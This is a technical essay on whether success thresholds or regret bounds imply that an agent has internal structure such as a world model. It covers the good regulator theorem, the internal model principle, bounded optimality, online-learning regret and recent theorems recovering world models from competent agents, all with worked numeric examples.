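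Reaching a small target from a broad basin of starting points still doesn't imply much about a system's internal workings. A ball released anywhere in a steep valley rolls to the bottom, and rolls back down if someone pushes it part of the way up. The ball meets any success threshold but contains no model of the valley. *Defining optimization* lists such cases among the difficulties for any definition of optimisation, since most people are interested in optimisation that is in some way surprising or impressive.

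Flint accepts that a ball rolling down a slope is part of an optimising system, but calls the system weak. A barrier would stop the ball, whereas a robot trying to get it to the bottom could lift it over. The system with the robot has the same target but can cope with many more kinds of disturbance. This seems right, and it makes the definition depend less on how often a system succeeds and more on which disturbances it can overcome.

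A system can be very robust without looking like an agent. A tree grows to its full size from a seed or a sapling, and may grow a new trunk if someone cuts it down. Flint argues that a tree can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. The system with the robot is easy to divide this way. The robot is also easy to redirect, because a tiny change to its memory can give it a different target, whereas giving a tree differently shaped leaves would mean changing the genes in all its cells.

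### Steering from a distance

Wentworth's version of the agent-structure problem starts from a similar idea of success. It assumes that a system steers distant parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states. Wentworth hopes to conclude that the system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system becomes larger or more powerful. The wording came from another researcher, Thomas Kwa, and Wentworth added "robustly" after a commenter noticed that it didn't mention robustness.

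The discussion of his post shows how much depends on that word. A nuclear bomb reliably transforms distant objects, but it does the same thing whatever its surroundings are like. A program that exploits a security flaw may take over thousands of computers without any model or plan, until somebody fixes the flaw. An attacker who could plan would look for another flaw. Natural selection was the example that the commenters found hardest to classify, since it adapts to almost anything and has no obvious place where a model or a plan would be. (One of them suggested that a convincing thermostat would have to keep a room warm against a hostile civilisation trying to cool it.)

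Altair's 2024 formalism was an attempt to state the problem in mathematics. It has a class of environments, which share one set of states so that performance in one can be compared with performance in another, and a class of policies. Altair gives each policy an internal state and a program, because he needs to talk about its structure as well as its behaviour. He runs every policy in every environment for $t$ steps and gives it one overall score, $\text{perf}(\pi, t)$. Then he keeps only the policies that score at least $r$:

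$$\text{POL}(t,r) = \{\pi : \text{perf}(\pi,t) \ge r\}.$$

Altair also limits the length of the programs to $n$, mainly to exclude enormous look-up tables. He still needs a function, $\text{struct}(\pi)$, that would rate how agent-like a policy's structure is from 0 to 1, but no one has defined it yet. He hopes that the surviving policies have more agent structure when they have run for longer, the required score is higher, and the programs are shorter.

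Raising the required score causes trouble. If the agent has two possible actions at each step, there are only $2^t$ sequences of actions it could have taken after $t$ steps, and so only finitely many scores it could have reached. One of those scores is the highest. If $r$ goes to infinity with $t$ fixed, it eventually passes that score and no policy is left. Altair therefore replaces $r$ with $\delta$, the difference from ideal performance. (It is a plain difference, so in the terms used earlier it is additive regret.) The theorem he would like says that

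$$\text{struct}(\pi) \ge 1 - g(t,\delta,n)$$

for every policy that survives the filter, where $g$ is some function that goes to zero in the limit.

The limit he prints has both $t$ and $\delta$ going to infinity. That does not fit his definition, because a policy may be as bad as it likes if its allowed distance from the ideal is infinite. The limit should presumably be

$$\lim_{t\to\infty,\ \delta\to 0} g(t,\delta,n) = 0.$$

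It looks like a leftover from the version with $r$, which would have to increase. Another of his candidate limits still has $r$ going to infinity, although $r$ no longer appears in the function.

So an attempt to build a theory on an absolute standard ended up with a regret bound. This matters less than it may seem, at least when each policy gets only one score. Suppose the score is the number of mazes solved out of 100, and five mazes have no exit, so the best possible score is 95. Requiring a score of at least 90 then selects exactly the same policies as requiring a score within 5 of the best. The two requirements differ when tightened, because no policy can score 96 but some policies match the best score. They also differ on another set of 100 mazes where half have no exit, because no policy can score 90 there, but one that solves 45 is still within 5 of the best.

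Altair could also have kept the absolute standard and excluded the mazes without exits, as an attainable-goal threshold would. That works for mazes, where a good enough policy is certain to succeed. If chance plays a part, fewer goals count as $\theta$ approaches 1, until the only ones left are those that some policy can achieve with certainty. An agent could then meet the standard while being very bad at every goal that involves risk.

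Perfect performance does not guarantee structure. In mazes without loops, following the left wall has zero regret. Altair therefore wants a diverse class of environments, though he does not specify how diverse. Control theorists have proved more exact results about what a system needs to stay on target, because they study devices, such as thermostats and autopilots, that hold a quantity at a desired value despite disturbances.

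### How many responses a regulator needs

The simplest result is the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby published in the 1950s. It gives the minimum number of different responses a regulator needs to keep outcomes within acceptable limits.

Suppose there are $|D|$ equally likely disturbances, $|R|$ available responses, and $|G|$ acceptable outcomes. Suppose also that if the regulator always made the same response, different disturbances would lead to different outcomes. One response can then produce an acceptable outcome for at most $|G|$ of the disturbances, and all the responses together can do so for at most $|R||G|$ of them. Hence

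$$V \le \frac{|R|\,|G|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{so a threshold of } \theta \text{ requires} \qquad |R| \ge \frac{\theta\,|D|}{|G|}.$$

With twelve disturbances and two acceptable outcomes, a regulator needs six responses to succeed every time. It still needs six for a success threshold of 0.9, because five responses can handle at most ten of the twelve disturbances, a success probability of 0.83. For a threshold of 0.5, it needs three.

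A regulator with six responses must match them to the disturbances to benefit from having them, so its actions must carry information about which disturbance occurred. A success threshold is enough to prove this, without reference to the best possible policy. But this is information in the weak sense, as when an agent's going left shows that going right cannot be much better. The result also assumes that no single response works against many disturbances. Thick insulation, for example, protects a room from cold winds from every direction without having to respond to any of them.

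### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) later aimed to prove a stronger claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, that anyone who designs a regulator, of airport traffic for example, has to build a model of the system. They also concluded that the brain would have to form models of its surroundings to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival.

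Conant and Ashby begin with a success standard. A hunter shooting at a passing pheasant is a good regulator if the shot hits the bird for every combination of the bird's angle, the wind and the light, which amounts to a threshold of 1. They then mention two other standards and adopt one for their theorem, which requires the entropy of the outcome to be as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. Since the regulator has to reach the lowest entropy that any regulator could reach, this is a standard of optimality, like zero regret.

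For the proof, suppose that in some state of the system the regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Overall, A happens 60% of the time and B 40%, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the regulator chooses A a little more often in that state, so that the overall figures become 70% and 30%, the entropy falls to 0.88 bits. A regulator that minimizes entropy therefore always produces the same outcome in a given state. It may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this is needlessly complicated. The simplest optimal regulator makes one response in each state, so its responses are a function of the states. Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

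In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth calls the title of the original good regulator paper extremely misleading. The proof assumes that the regulator can already see the system's state, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it. A regulator that just copies the state to its output would count as a model of the system, and so would the constant policy that Richens and colleagues object to.

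A commenter on Wentworth's post adds that a regulator can minimise entropy by giving up. Suppose that sweeping keeps a town's streets clean except on the one day in ten when there is a gale, and that unswept streets are always full of rubbish. A town that sweeps every day has clean streets 90% of the time and an entropy of 0.47 bits. A town that never sweeps has zero entropy, so by this measure it is the good regulator. A success threshold of 0.9 for clean streets picks the town that sweeps, which most people would prefer. The threshold doesn't reveal any more structure, though, because sweeping every day is also a constant policy.

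Another commenter defends Conant and Ashby by saying that "good" only means good at keeping the outcome regular, a definition Conant and Ashby state openly. Wentworth also finds entropy acceptable, since one can redefine the outcome so that minimising its entropy amounts to maximising expected utility. The theorem's weakness is its definition of a model. When Wentworth set out the agent-structure problem in 2022, he said this theorem would not count as a solution, because it only shows that regulators behave *as if* they had a certain structure.

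His repair changes the regulator's task. The regulator first receives data about the system and decides what to remember. It then learns which of many games it has to play, and must choose its action using only what it remembered. Suppose the data is a weather forecast, which gives either a 60% or a 70% chance of rain. Later somebody offers a bet that wins $35 if it rains and loses $65 if it does not. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 65%, so an optimal regulator has to remember which forecast it saw.

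Wentworth requires the set of games to be rich enough that whenever two bodies of data justify different beliefs about the system, the best action differs in at least one game. An optimal regulator must then store enough information to distinguish those beliefs. If it also stores as little as possible, its memory contains exactly the probabilities that the data justify, and Wentworth argues that this deserves to be called a model.

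The repair works because the regulator has to be ready for many different games, but it also relies on the regulator playing optimally. If the regulator only had to be right at least 60% of the time when predicting whether it will rain, it could answer "rain" after either forecast and remember nothing.

### The internal model principle

Control theory offers a better example of a target that an agent can meet only if it has a particular internal structure. Francis and Wonham (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, showed that a controller of a linear system can keep an error at zero despite small changes in the system only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

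A heated room shows how this works. Let $e_t$ be the number of degrees by which the room is too cold at step $t$. The neighbouring rooms are at the right temperature, so a tenth of any gap closes by itself at each step. A draft cools the room by $d$ degrees per step, and the heater warms it by $u_t$ degrees:

$$e_{t+1} = 0.9\,e_t - u_t + d.$$

The simplest controller heats in proportion to the error, $u_t = k e_t$. The error then settles at $d/(0.1+k)$, which is 2 degrees for a draft of 1 degree and $k = 0.4$. It cannot settle at zero, because the heater would then be off and the draft would cool the room again. Increasing $k$ reduces the error, but from $k = 1.9$ the corrections are so large that the temperature no longer settles. With this draft, the lasting error is therefore always more than half a degree.

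If the engineer knows that the draft is 1 degree, the controller can always supply 1 degree of heating and also respond to errors. The error is then zero until the draft gets stronger or the heater gets weaker.

A third design adds up all past errors in a running total $w$, and heats partly in proportion to that total:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + e_t, \qquad u_t = 0.4\,e_t + 0.1\,w_t.$$

Engineers call this an integrator. As long as the room is too cold, the total rises and so does the heating. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the temperature settles, it settles at the right value. The lasting errors of the three designs, all with $k = 0.4$, are as follows.

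| Controller | Draft of 1 | Draft of 1.5 | Draft of 1, heater at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.38 |
| Proportional with fixed heating of 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Proportional with integrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the error is zero, the integrator follows the rule $w_{t+1} = w_t$, which has the same form as the constant draft's rule, $d_{t+1} = d_t$. In this sense, the controller contains a copy of the process behind the disturbance, although that process is so simple here that it is easy to miss.

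The copy is easier to see if the draft is alternately warm and cold. Let it swing by 1 degree in either direction on a cycle of 24 steps, and suppose that the heater can also cool. With the integrator, the error keeps swinging by 2.3 degrees in either direction. That is worse than the 1.9 degrees of the proportional controller, because the running total is always out of date. To cancel this draft, the controller must produce an oscillation of its own at moments when there is no error to respond to. Any regular oscillation with a period of 24 steps, whatever its size and timing, obeys the rule

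$$d_{t+1} = 2\cos(15^\circ)\,d_t - d_{t-1}.$$

The engineer therefore replaces the running total with a quantity that follows the same rule whenever the error is zero:

$$w_{t+1} = 2\cos(15^\circ)\,w_t - w_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad u_t = 0.4\,e_t + 0.1\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

Past errors set the size and timing of the controller's oscillation, and the remaining error shrinks by about nine tenths with each cycle. The copy is specific to the cycle length, so the same controller leaves an error that swings by 2.6 degrees against a draft with a cycle of 12 steps.

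### Why the copy is necessary

These examples show that a copy is sufficient. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives a simple argument that it is also necessary. The argument uses only sets and functions, so it doesn't depend on the system being linear. It assumes that the system eventually reaches zero error and stays there, and that the controller receives only the error from outside. While the error is zero, the controller's next state therefore depends only on its present state. The other important assumption is that different states of the outside world eventually make a difference to the controller.

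Suppose that two different states of the outside world, both with zero error, occur with the controller in the same internal state. The controller would then go through the same sequence of states forever in both cases, which contradicts the last assumption. Each state of the outside world must therefore have its own controller state, and the controller must change state whenever the outside world does.

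*The Internal Model Principle*, a post from a Dovetail research fellowship that explains the proof, points out that the result can be trivial. If two outside states never require different behaviour from the controller, the last assumption can hold only if they count as the same state. In some systems this leaves one state outside and one in the controller, so the controller "models" the world only in the sense that one state corresponds to the other. The principle is informative to the extent that the controller has to do different things at different times.

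Wonham argues that robustness requires the controller to respond only to the error, which answers the worry that assuming this builds in the conclusion. Fixed heating of 1 degree exactly offsets a 1-degree draft without measuring anything, but it stops working once the draft or the heater changes. If the error must stay at zero for a sufficiently rich range of such changes, the controller has to run on its own whenever the error is zero, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

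Conant and Ashby, by contrast, called control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since something has to go wrong before the controller responds. A cow's brain has a centre that generates heat when its blood cools, but normally the cow senses cold air on its skin and reacts before its blood has cooled. The two views are compatible. An integrator lets the room get cold when the draft starts, and only then brings the error to zero. It can do so because a constant draft is predictable once it has started. If the draft changed at random at every step, some error would always remain.

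The ball in the valley, the town that sweeps every day and the left-wall rule all succeed reliably with one fixed way of acting. Raising $\theta$ would not force any of them to become more complicated, because they do not need to track any changes in their surroundings. The heater differs because the draft varies in strength, and the right amount of heating varies with it. A success standard can reveal structure in a system when the system has to track variation to succeed.

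How much structure success reveals depends on how small the permitted error is. The internal model principle requires an error of exactly zero, but most success standards are more tolerant. If the room may be up to 1 degree too cold and the draft never exceeds 1 degree, a proportional controller with $k = 0.9$ is good enough, even though it has no memory. If the limit is half a degree, no proportional controller can meet it, but an imperfect integrator might, such as one that loses a fixed fraction of its running total at every step. If it loses 10%, the lasting error is 0.67 degrees, and if it loses 1%, the error is 0.10 degrees. In this family of controllers, the smaller the permitted error, the more closely the controller's rule must match that of the draft.

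Even an exact copy of how the disturbance develops over time is much less than the world model that Richens and colleagues recover from an agent with low regret, because it contains no estimate of what the controller's own actions do. In the room, the running total settles at 10 when the draft is 1 degree and the heater works normally. It settles at 12.5 if the heater drops to 80% of its power, or if the heater is fine and the draft rises to 1.25 degrees. The room is at the right temperature in both cases, and nobody could tell from the controller which had happened.

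## Competence as low regret against the best of a restricted class

A chess program that searched every line of play to the end of the game would find the best move, but it would lose on time long before finishing the search. Russell and Subramanian (1995) remark in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that such a program may take $10^{50}$ times too long. The best attainable probability $V^*$ is a maximum over all policies, including those that no machine could carry out in time. An agent may fall short of $V^*$ because it is badly designed, but also because it has slow hardware or lacks facts that it had no chance to observe. A fairer comparator would be the best policy among those with the same limits as the agent.

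### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian take the limits from the machine. A machine $M$ can run a finite set of programs, $L_M$, and each program produces one policy when it runs on $M$. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine does better on average over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

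Here $V$ is expected utility, including the effect of any delay while the program calculates. At least one program always meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory holds about 67 million bits, so it has about $2^{67\text{ million}}$ possible programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess, though nobody knows which.

The best program can be found in simpler cases. Suppose an agent must act within 6 seconds and has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and choose actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. The best program runs the 5-second procedure and expects 0.5. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure would finish in 3.5 seconds, so the best program would run it and expect 0.7. The best program for the slow machine therefore has a normalised regret of (0.7 − 0.5)/0.7, or about 0.29, against the best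 program for the fast one.

Now suppose that the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds. A program that runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one has a result worth 0.2 from second 2 and one worth 0.5 from second 7, so its expected value is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Running only the 5-second procedure also gives 0.25, and no other program does better. Two different programs are therefore optimal, so an observer who knew the machine and saw optimal performance still could not tell how the program works. Russell and Subramanian do not claim that an observer could. They treat the procedures as black boxes, and their definition of an agent leaves open whether it thinks at all.

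An agent can learn to come close to this standard without any assumptions about the environment. The learner tries out procedures from a finite language on training episodes, keeps one for each running time, and estimates how good each is. If every procedure it keeps is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available and every estimate is within $\varepsilon_q$ of the truth, the finished program falls short of the best one by at most $\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q$. For errors of 0.05 and 0.02, that is an additive regret of 0.09. The guarantee can be this general because it only limits how far the program falls short of the best available procedure, so a useless program meets the bound if all the available procedures are useless.

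Exact bounded optimality is hard to achieve for richer sets of programs, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser version, in which a program counts as optimal if it would do as well as the others when given a machine faster by some constant factor. This lets them build a single program that handles many kinds of time pressure. It runs a series of solutions designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and on a machine four times as fast it does at least as well as programs designed for one particular kind of deadline. When delay reduces the value of a result and there is no signal at the deadline, the program needs an aspiration level, Simon's term, to know when to stop. They calculate that level from what the best program would achieve, so the success threshold in this case is derived from a regret standard.

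### The best fixed policy in hindsight

Online learning restricts the comparator to a set $H$ of "experts", which are simply rules that recommend an action each time. The agent's external regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \max_{h \in H} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(h) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward the agent received and $r_t(h)$ is what it would have received by following expert $h$. The usual requirement, sometimes called Hannan-consistency, is that $R_T$ grow more slowly than $T$, so that the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

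How strict the low-regret requirement is depends on the experts. Suppose the agent has to predict rain, its two experts are "always rain" and "never rain", and it rains every other day. Each expert is right half the time. An agent that tosses a coin is also right about half the time, so it meets the requirement without learning the simple alternating pattern.

Calculating regret also requires a value for what the agent would have received by acting otherwise, a requirement that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) wanted to avoid in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. They consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives a reward of 1 if the agent's own program, run on the same problem, chooses A, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent gets 0 whenever it chooses B, so it should choose A every time. But whenever it chooses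 A, B would have given 1, so its regret against "always B" is 0.5 per round.

The agent can lower its regret by earning less. If it takes A in half of the rounds, it earns 0.25 per round, while each fixed choice would have earned 0.5. Its regret is 0.25, the lowest that any deterministic agent can reach. An agent that can randomise independently of the problems can reduce its average regret to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require randomising, particularly when minimising regret can mean giving up rewards.

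### Bounded inductive rationality

Their own criterion uses only rewards that the agent actually receives. In each round the agent chooses an option and estimates what it will get. There is also a set of hypotheses, for example all those computable within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and states a reward, called its promise. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

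- in the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average;
- if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and in these tests the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

So the agent may ignore an attractive promise only if it has evidence against it.

One of their examples is a series of bets on remote binary digits of $\pi$, which seem unpredictable without enormous amounts of computation. In each round the agent can take a sure payment $x$ or receive the digit itself, 0 or 1. The hypothesis "take the sure payment and expect $x$" is always correct, so the agent's estimate of its reward must eventually be at least $x$. The hypothesis "take the digit and expect slightly less than one half" also passes testing, so the estimate must be at least about one half. Since the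 estimates may not exceed the rewards on average, the agent has to earn the larger of $x$ and one half. It can do that only by nearly always taking the digit when $x$ is below one half and the payment when $x$ is above.

If the payment is 0.6, this agent earns 0.6. An agent with unlimited computing power would know each digit in advance and earn 0.8. The bounded agent's normalised regret against the best possible policy is therefore 0.25. No amount of experience will reduce this regret, which seems a good reason not to call the agent incompetent.

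Such agents can be built by having hypotheses bid for control of each decision, as Oesterheld and colleagues do. The highest bidder pays the reward it predicted and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that predicts too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which adds up without limit over time and funds further tests. The main weakness of the criterion is that it concerns only the limit, so an agent can meet it even after doing very badly for the first billion rounds.

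An agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a given time limit cannot itself run within that limit, except in trivial cases. If it could, some hypothesis in the class could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option, and promise slightly more than the agent's estimate. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never get evidence against the promise. Meeting this standard therefore takes slightly more computation than running any hypothesis in the class.

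### One comparator for each goal, or one for all

Restricting the class may have no effect if the comparator can change from goal to goal. For the either-or goals from the worked example, with $p = 0.3$, 50 attempts, and $k$ from 0 to 50, suppose the class contains only two policies, one that always declares "at most $k$" and one that always declares "more than $k$". Both carry out their declaration perfectly, and neither requires knowledge of $p$.

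If the comparator is the better of these two policies for each goal, it does as well as the best possible policy, even though neither policy uses $p$, because for any $k$ one of the two declarations is the best one. Its average probability of success over the 51 goals is 0.95. An agent with low regret against this comparator on every goal must switch declarations near $k = 15$, so an observer can recover $p$ as precisely as before.

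If a single policy is the comparator for all 51 goals, much less follows. "At most" averages 0.71 and "more than" averages 0.29, so an agent that always declares "at most" has no regret. In general, "at most" averages $1 - np/(n+1)$, which is the higher average when $p$ is below 0.51. So an observer who knows that the agent matches the comparator and sees it always declare "at most" learns only that $p$ is not above about one half.

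An agent can also match this comparator while responding to $k$ very badly. If it declares "more than" for every $k$ below $s$ and "at most" from $s$ onwards, its average success probability is

$$1 - \frac{E|X - s|}{n+1},$$

where $X$ is the number of successes. This is at least 0.71 for every $s$ from 0 to 29. Reading $p$ off the switch would give anything from 0 to 0.58.

The comparator becomes demanding again if the class includes policies that switch, because the best single policy then switches at 15 and reaches the full average of 0.95. Bounded optimality and external regret both use one comparator for all goals, so they are demanding only if some single policy in the class responds well to the differences between goals. A rule with one switch is a very short program, so bounded optimality on almost any real machine would be about as demanding here as the unrestricted standard.

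### What the comparator can see

A class can also be limited by the information its policies use. For example, a robot enters a corridor with a charger around the corner at the far end, on the left or right with equal probability. A lamp at the entrance points to the correct side nine times out of ten. At the far end, the robot can no longer see the lamp, and both sides look the same.

| Information available to the comparator | Its success probability | Regret of a robot without memory | Regret of a robot that remembers the lamp |
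|---|---|---|---|
| Only the present view | 0.5 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Everything seen so far | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0 |
| The charger's true position | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A robot that always turns left matches the first comparator, so zero regret against that comparator requires no memory. Against a comparator that knows where the charger is, no robot can have a regret below 0.1. A robot would still need memory to keep its regret to 0.2, but choosing a sensible limit requires knowing how unreliable the lamp is. The comparator that has seen the same things as the robot avoids both problems. A robot can match it exactly, and any regret below 0.44 requires some memory. To keep its regret to 0.2, the robot must succeed at least 72% of the time. If it guesses whenever it forgets the lamp, it must remember the lamp in at least 55% of cases.

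### Bets on what the agent will observe

Nayebi turns this into a general theory. Each of his tests consists of a fixed series of actions and an event, which is a set of observations that might follow. The agent bets on whether the event will happen. The comparator knows the history of what the agent has seen but not the hidden state. If the event has probability $p$ given that history, the comparator wins with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$.

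His Theorem 5 concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, such as the two journeys down the corridor after different lamp signals. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the combinations of a pair and a test have two properties: the agent's memory is the same after both histories, and the tested event has probability at least $1/2 + \gamma$ after one history and at most $1/2 - \gamma$ after the other. The agent's average regret is then at least

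$$q \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

In the corridor, $\gamma$ is 0.4. If every test is about the charger, $q$ is 1 for a robot without memory, and the formula gives 0.44, exactly the regret in the table. But the bound depends on the choice of tests as well as on the agent. If only one test in ten is about the charger, the bound is 0.044, and a robot with an average regret of 0.05 may have no memory.

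Theorem 2 limits how often a competent agent can be wrong. If the average regret is $\bar\delta$ and a fraction $q_\gamma$ of the bets are clear, with the likelier side having probability at least $1/2+\gamma$, then the agent backs the wrong side of a clear bet at most a fraction

$$\frac{\bar\delta\,(1+2\gamma)}{4\gamma\,q_\gamma}$$

of the time. An average regret of 0.1 with half of the bets clear at $\gamma = 0.25$ allows up to 30% wrong choices. Nayebi also requires that some events be clearly likely and others clearly unlikely, since otherwise an agent could do well by always betting the same way.

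Even an optimal agent's bets may not reveal the probabilities. The robot should follow the lamp whether it is right 60% or 90% of the time. The charger's position is settled only once, so bets on repeated visits would not help the observer tell these cases apart. Nayebi's Proposition 1 shows that two environments with just four hidden states can have the same optimal bet on every test but different probabilities for some events. In fully observed environments, the observer could infer a transition's probability by setting goals about many independent attempts at it.

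He gets around this by offering a second option. The agent can back the event or choose a lottery that wins with a known probability $\lambda$, much like the sure payment in the bets on $\pi$. If the lamp is right 90% of the time and $\lambda$ takes the ten values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal robot backs the lamp nine times, so the estimate is 0.9. For $K$ equally spaced values of $\lambda$ and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, Theorem 3 gives

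$$\text{mean squared error} \le 2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With ten values, the typical error is at most 0.05 for an optimal agent and 0.15 for one with an average regret of 0.01. Always guessing one half would give a squared error of at most 0.25, so the theorem is informative only for an average regret below 0.125.

The observer recovers predictions about observations in this way, not the hidden transition probabilities. Under Theorem 4, the observer can also recover rules for updating the predictions after each action and observation. The theorem assumes that the predictions for some finite set of tests determine all the others, and that the updates are linear. It also requires very low regret. For example, in an environment with two actions, two observations, and two basic tests whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 after one history and the reverse after another, the condition that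 guarantees Nayebi's error bound requires an average regret of at most 0.004.

Nayebi draws some broader conclusions that seem to me weaker than their names suggest. He derives "informational modularity" from tests that fall into separate blocks, but he shows only that memory must preserve the distinctions each block tests, which a single undivided memory could do. He also proves that the memories of two competent agents must be the same up to relabelling, assuming that neither draws any unnecessary distinctions. Low regret does not imply that assumption, since an agent can remember a great deal that it never uses.

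### Goals about states the agent cannot see

Cifuentes approaches partial observation with the original either-or goals. He still requires low regret on every goal, and proves three results.

| Result | Agent | What it sees | Goals | Regret covered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2 | May randomise | Full state | All of depth $2n+1$ | $\delta < 1/2$ | Order $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Theorem 3 | May randomise | Partial observations | The same, stated in terms of hidden states | $\delta < 1/2$ | Order $1/\sqrt n$ |
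| Theorem 4 | Deterministic | Full state | Two sequences each, depth $6n+1$ | $\delta < 1/2$ | Order $\log n / n$ |

The guarantee for randomising agents weakens quite slowly as regret approaches 1/2, where the coin-tosser described earlier meets the bound. With $p = 0.3$ and 50 attempts, the guaranteed upper limit on error rises from 0.12 at $\delta = 0.2$ to 0.17 at $\delta = 0.4$ and 0.25 at $\delta = 0.49$.

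By Theorem 3, an observer can recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices even in environments where all states look the same. This works because the either-or goals have no deadline. After its opening declaration, an agent can move completely at random and will eventually make all $n$ attempts without knowing where it is. The best policy that observes nothing therefore succeeds as often as the best policy that observes everything, so restricting the comparator makes no difference. The agent only has to make the right declaration, which requires knowing $p$.

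But if every state looks the same, the agent can't learn $p$ from its observations, because they don't show whether a move succeeded. Unless it has another source of information, such as a designer who knows the environment, it could meet the bound only by luck. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and notes that the agent can achieve a goal without realising it. He adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false, and that goals stated in terms of observations would not require the agent to know the hidden probabilities. Nayebi's tests are stated in terms of observations, so the two sets of results are about different questions.

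Theorem 4 requires a less general agent. The agent only has to handle goals like those in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, which offer a run of successes or a run of failures, so the number of possible goals grows exponentially with depth instead of doubly exponentially. A small regret has little effect with such goals. When $p = 0.3$, each additional success makes the run of successes less likely by a factor of 0.3. A regret of 0.2 lets the agent choose an option 20% less likely than the other, which corresponds to less than a fifth of one additional success. Cifuentes assumes $\delta < 1/2$ here only to simplify the proof and thinks the method probably works for any $\delta$.

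For an optimal agent and $p = 0.3$, the explicit bound in his proof, $2\log(n+1)/n$, is 0.16 after 50 attempts, while Richens and colleagues guarantee 0.065. Despite its faster rate, his bound is tighter only after about 900 attempts. He proves these extensions separately, so none of the three theorems covers a randomising agent that is competent only on the simpler goals.

### Matching a class and beating it

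If an agent does only as well as the best member of a class, it might be that member, so we can infer nothing about its structure beyond what is true of that member. If it does better than every member on the same goals, it cannot belong to the class. For example, if robots without memory can find the charger at most 50% of the time, a robot that finds it 50% of the time may have no memory, but one that reliably finds it 80% of the time must have some. Similarly, if it rains every other day, a forecaster who is always right cannot be predicting rain every day or dry weather every day.

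We can also infer more about an agent from a larger lead. In the either-or example, an agent with one switch that averages more than 0.71 must respond to $k$ in some way, so it is outside the class, but it may still switch far from 15. If it averages at least 0.9, the switch must be between 11 and 19, and the estimate of $p$ between 0.22 and 0.38.

When the comparator can change from goal to goal, it may do better overall than any single policy in the class, so matching it can prove more than one would expect. An agent that matches it on all 51 either-or goals does better on average than either constant policy, so it cannot be one of them.

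The conclusion that can be drawn when an agent beats a class of policies depends on how the class is restricted. Beating all memoryless policies proves that the agent uses memory, and beating every program that fits on a small machine proves that it has more resources than that machine. Neither result proves that the agent has a model of the environment. Proving that in the same way would require a class that contains every policy an agent could follow without a model, and knowledge of how well the best of them performs.

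### The agent's own model as comparator

An agent may behave quite sensibly given what it believes and still do badly because its beliefs are wrong. Richens and colleagues describe a version of their definition that allows for this. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the agent's own model of the environment, and let $V_{\mathcal{M}}$ be the success probability that this model predicts. The agent must satisfy

$$V_{\mathcal{M}} \ge (1-\delta)\, V^*_{\mathcal{M}}$$

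for every goal up to the given depth. The class of policies is as large as before, but the model now decides which of them is best. The proof of the theorem stays the same, with the model in place of the environment, so the procedure recovers the agent's beliefs about the transition probabilities.

Suppose a move succeeds with probability 0.3 but the agent believes the probability is 0.5. With 50 attempts, the agent switches its declaration at $k = 25$, so the observer estimates the probability as 0.5. At $k = 20$ the agent declares "more than 20", expecting to succeed 90% of the time, but it succeeds about 5% of the time. Its regret against the best possible policy is therefore 0.95, even though its policy is optimal under its own model.

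Richens and colleagues note that this criterion requires much less of the agent than Savage's axioms do. The agent needs only a policy, not a ranking of all possible actions, and does not have to be perfectly consistent with its beliefs.

However, this version cannot show that an agent has a model, because it assumes one. If an agent always declares "at most", an observer would infer that it believes the move succeeds less than 1.4% of the time, although it might have no beliefs about the move. The observer could check for inconsistencies by estimating the same probability from different kinds of goals, such as long runs of successes or failures. If the estimates disagree by more than the error bounds allow, no single model can explain the agent's choices at that level of regret. If they agree, the observer can conclude only that the agent behaves as if it had the model.

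## What each criterion reveals about the environment

Suppose an observer gives the same either-or goals to two agents, knowing only that one meets a success threshold and the other meets a regret bound. The numbers from the worked example, $p = 0.3$ and 50 attempts, are enough to show how closely each agent's choices determine $p$, the probability that a move succeeds. Regret is again measured against the best possible policy for each goal, since the choices would reveal much less if it were measured against a single fixed comparator for all the goals.

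### How the criteria are related

An unconditional threshold implies a regret bound. If an agent reaches every goal with probability at least $\theta$, then, because $V^*$ is at most 1,

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{V}{V^*} \le 1 - \frac{\theta}{V^*} \le 1 - \theta.$$

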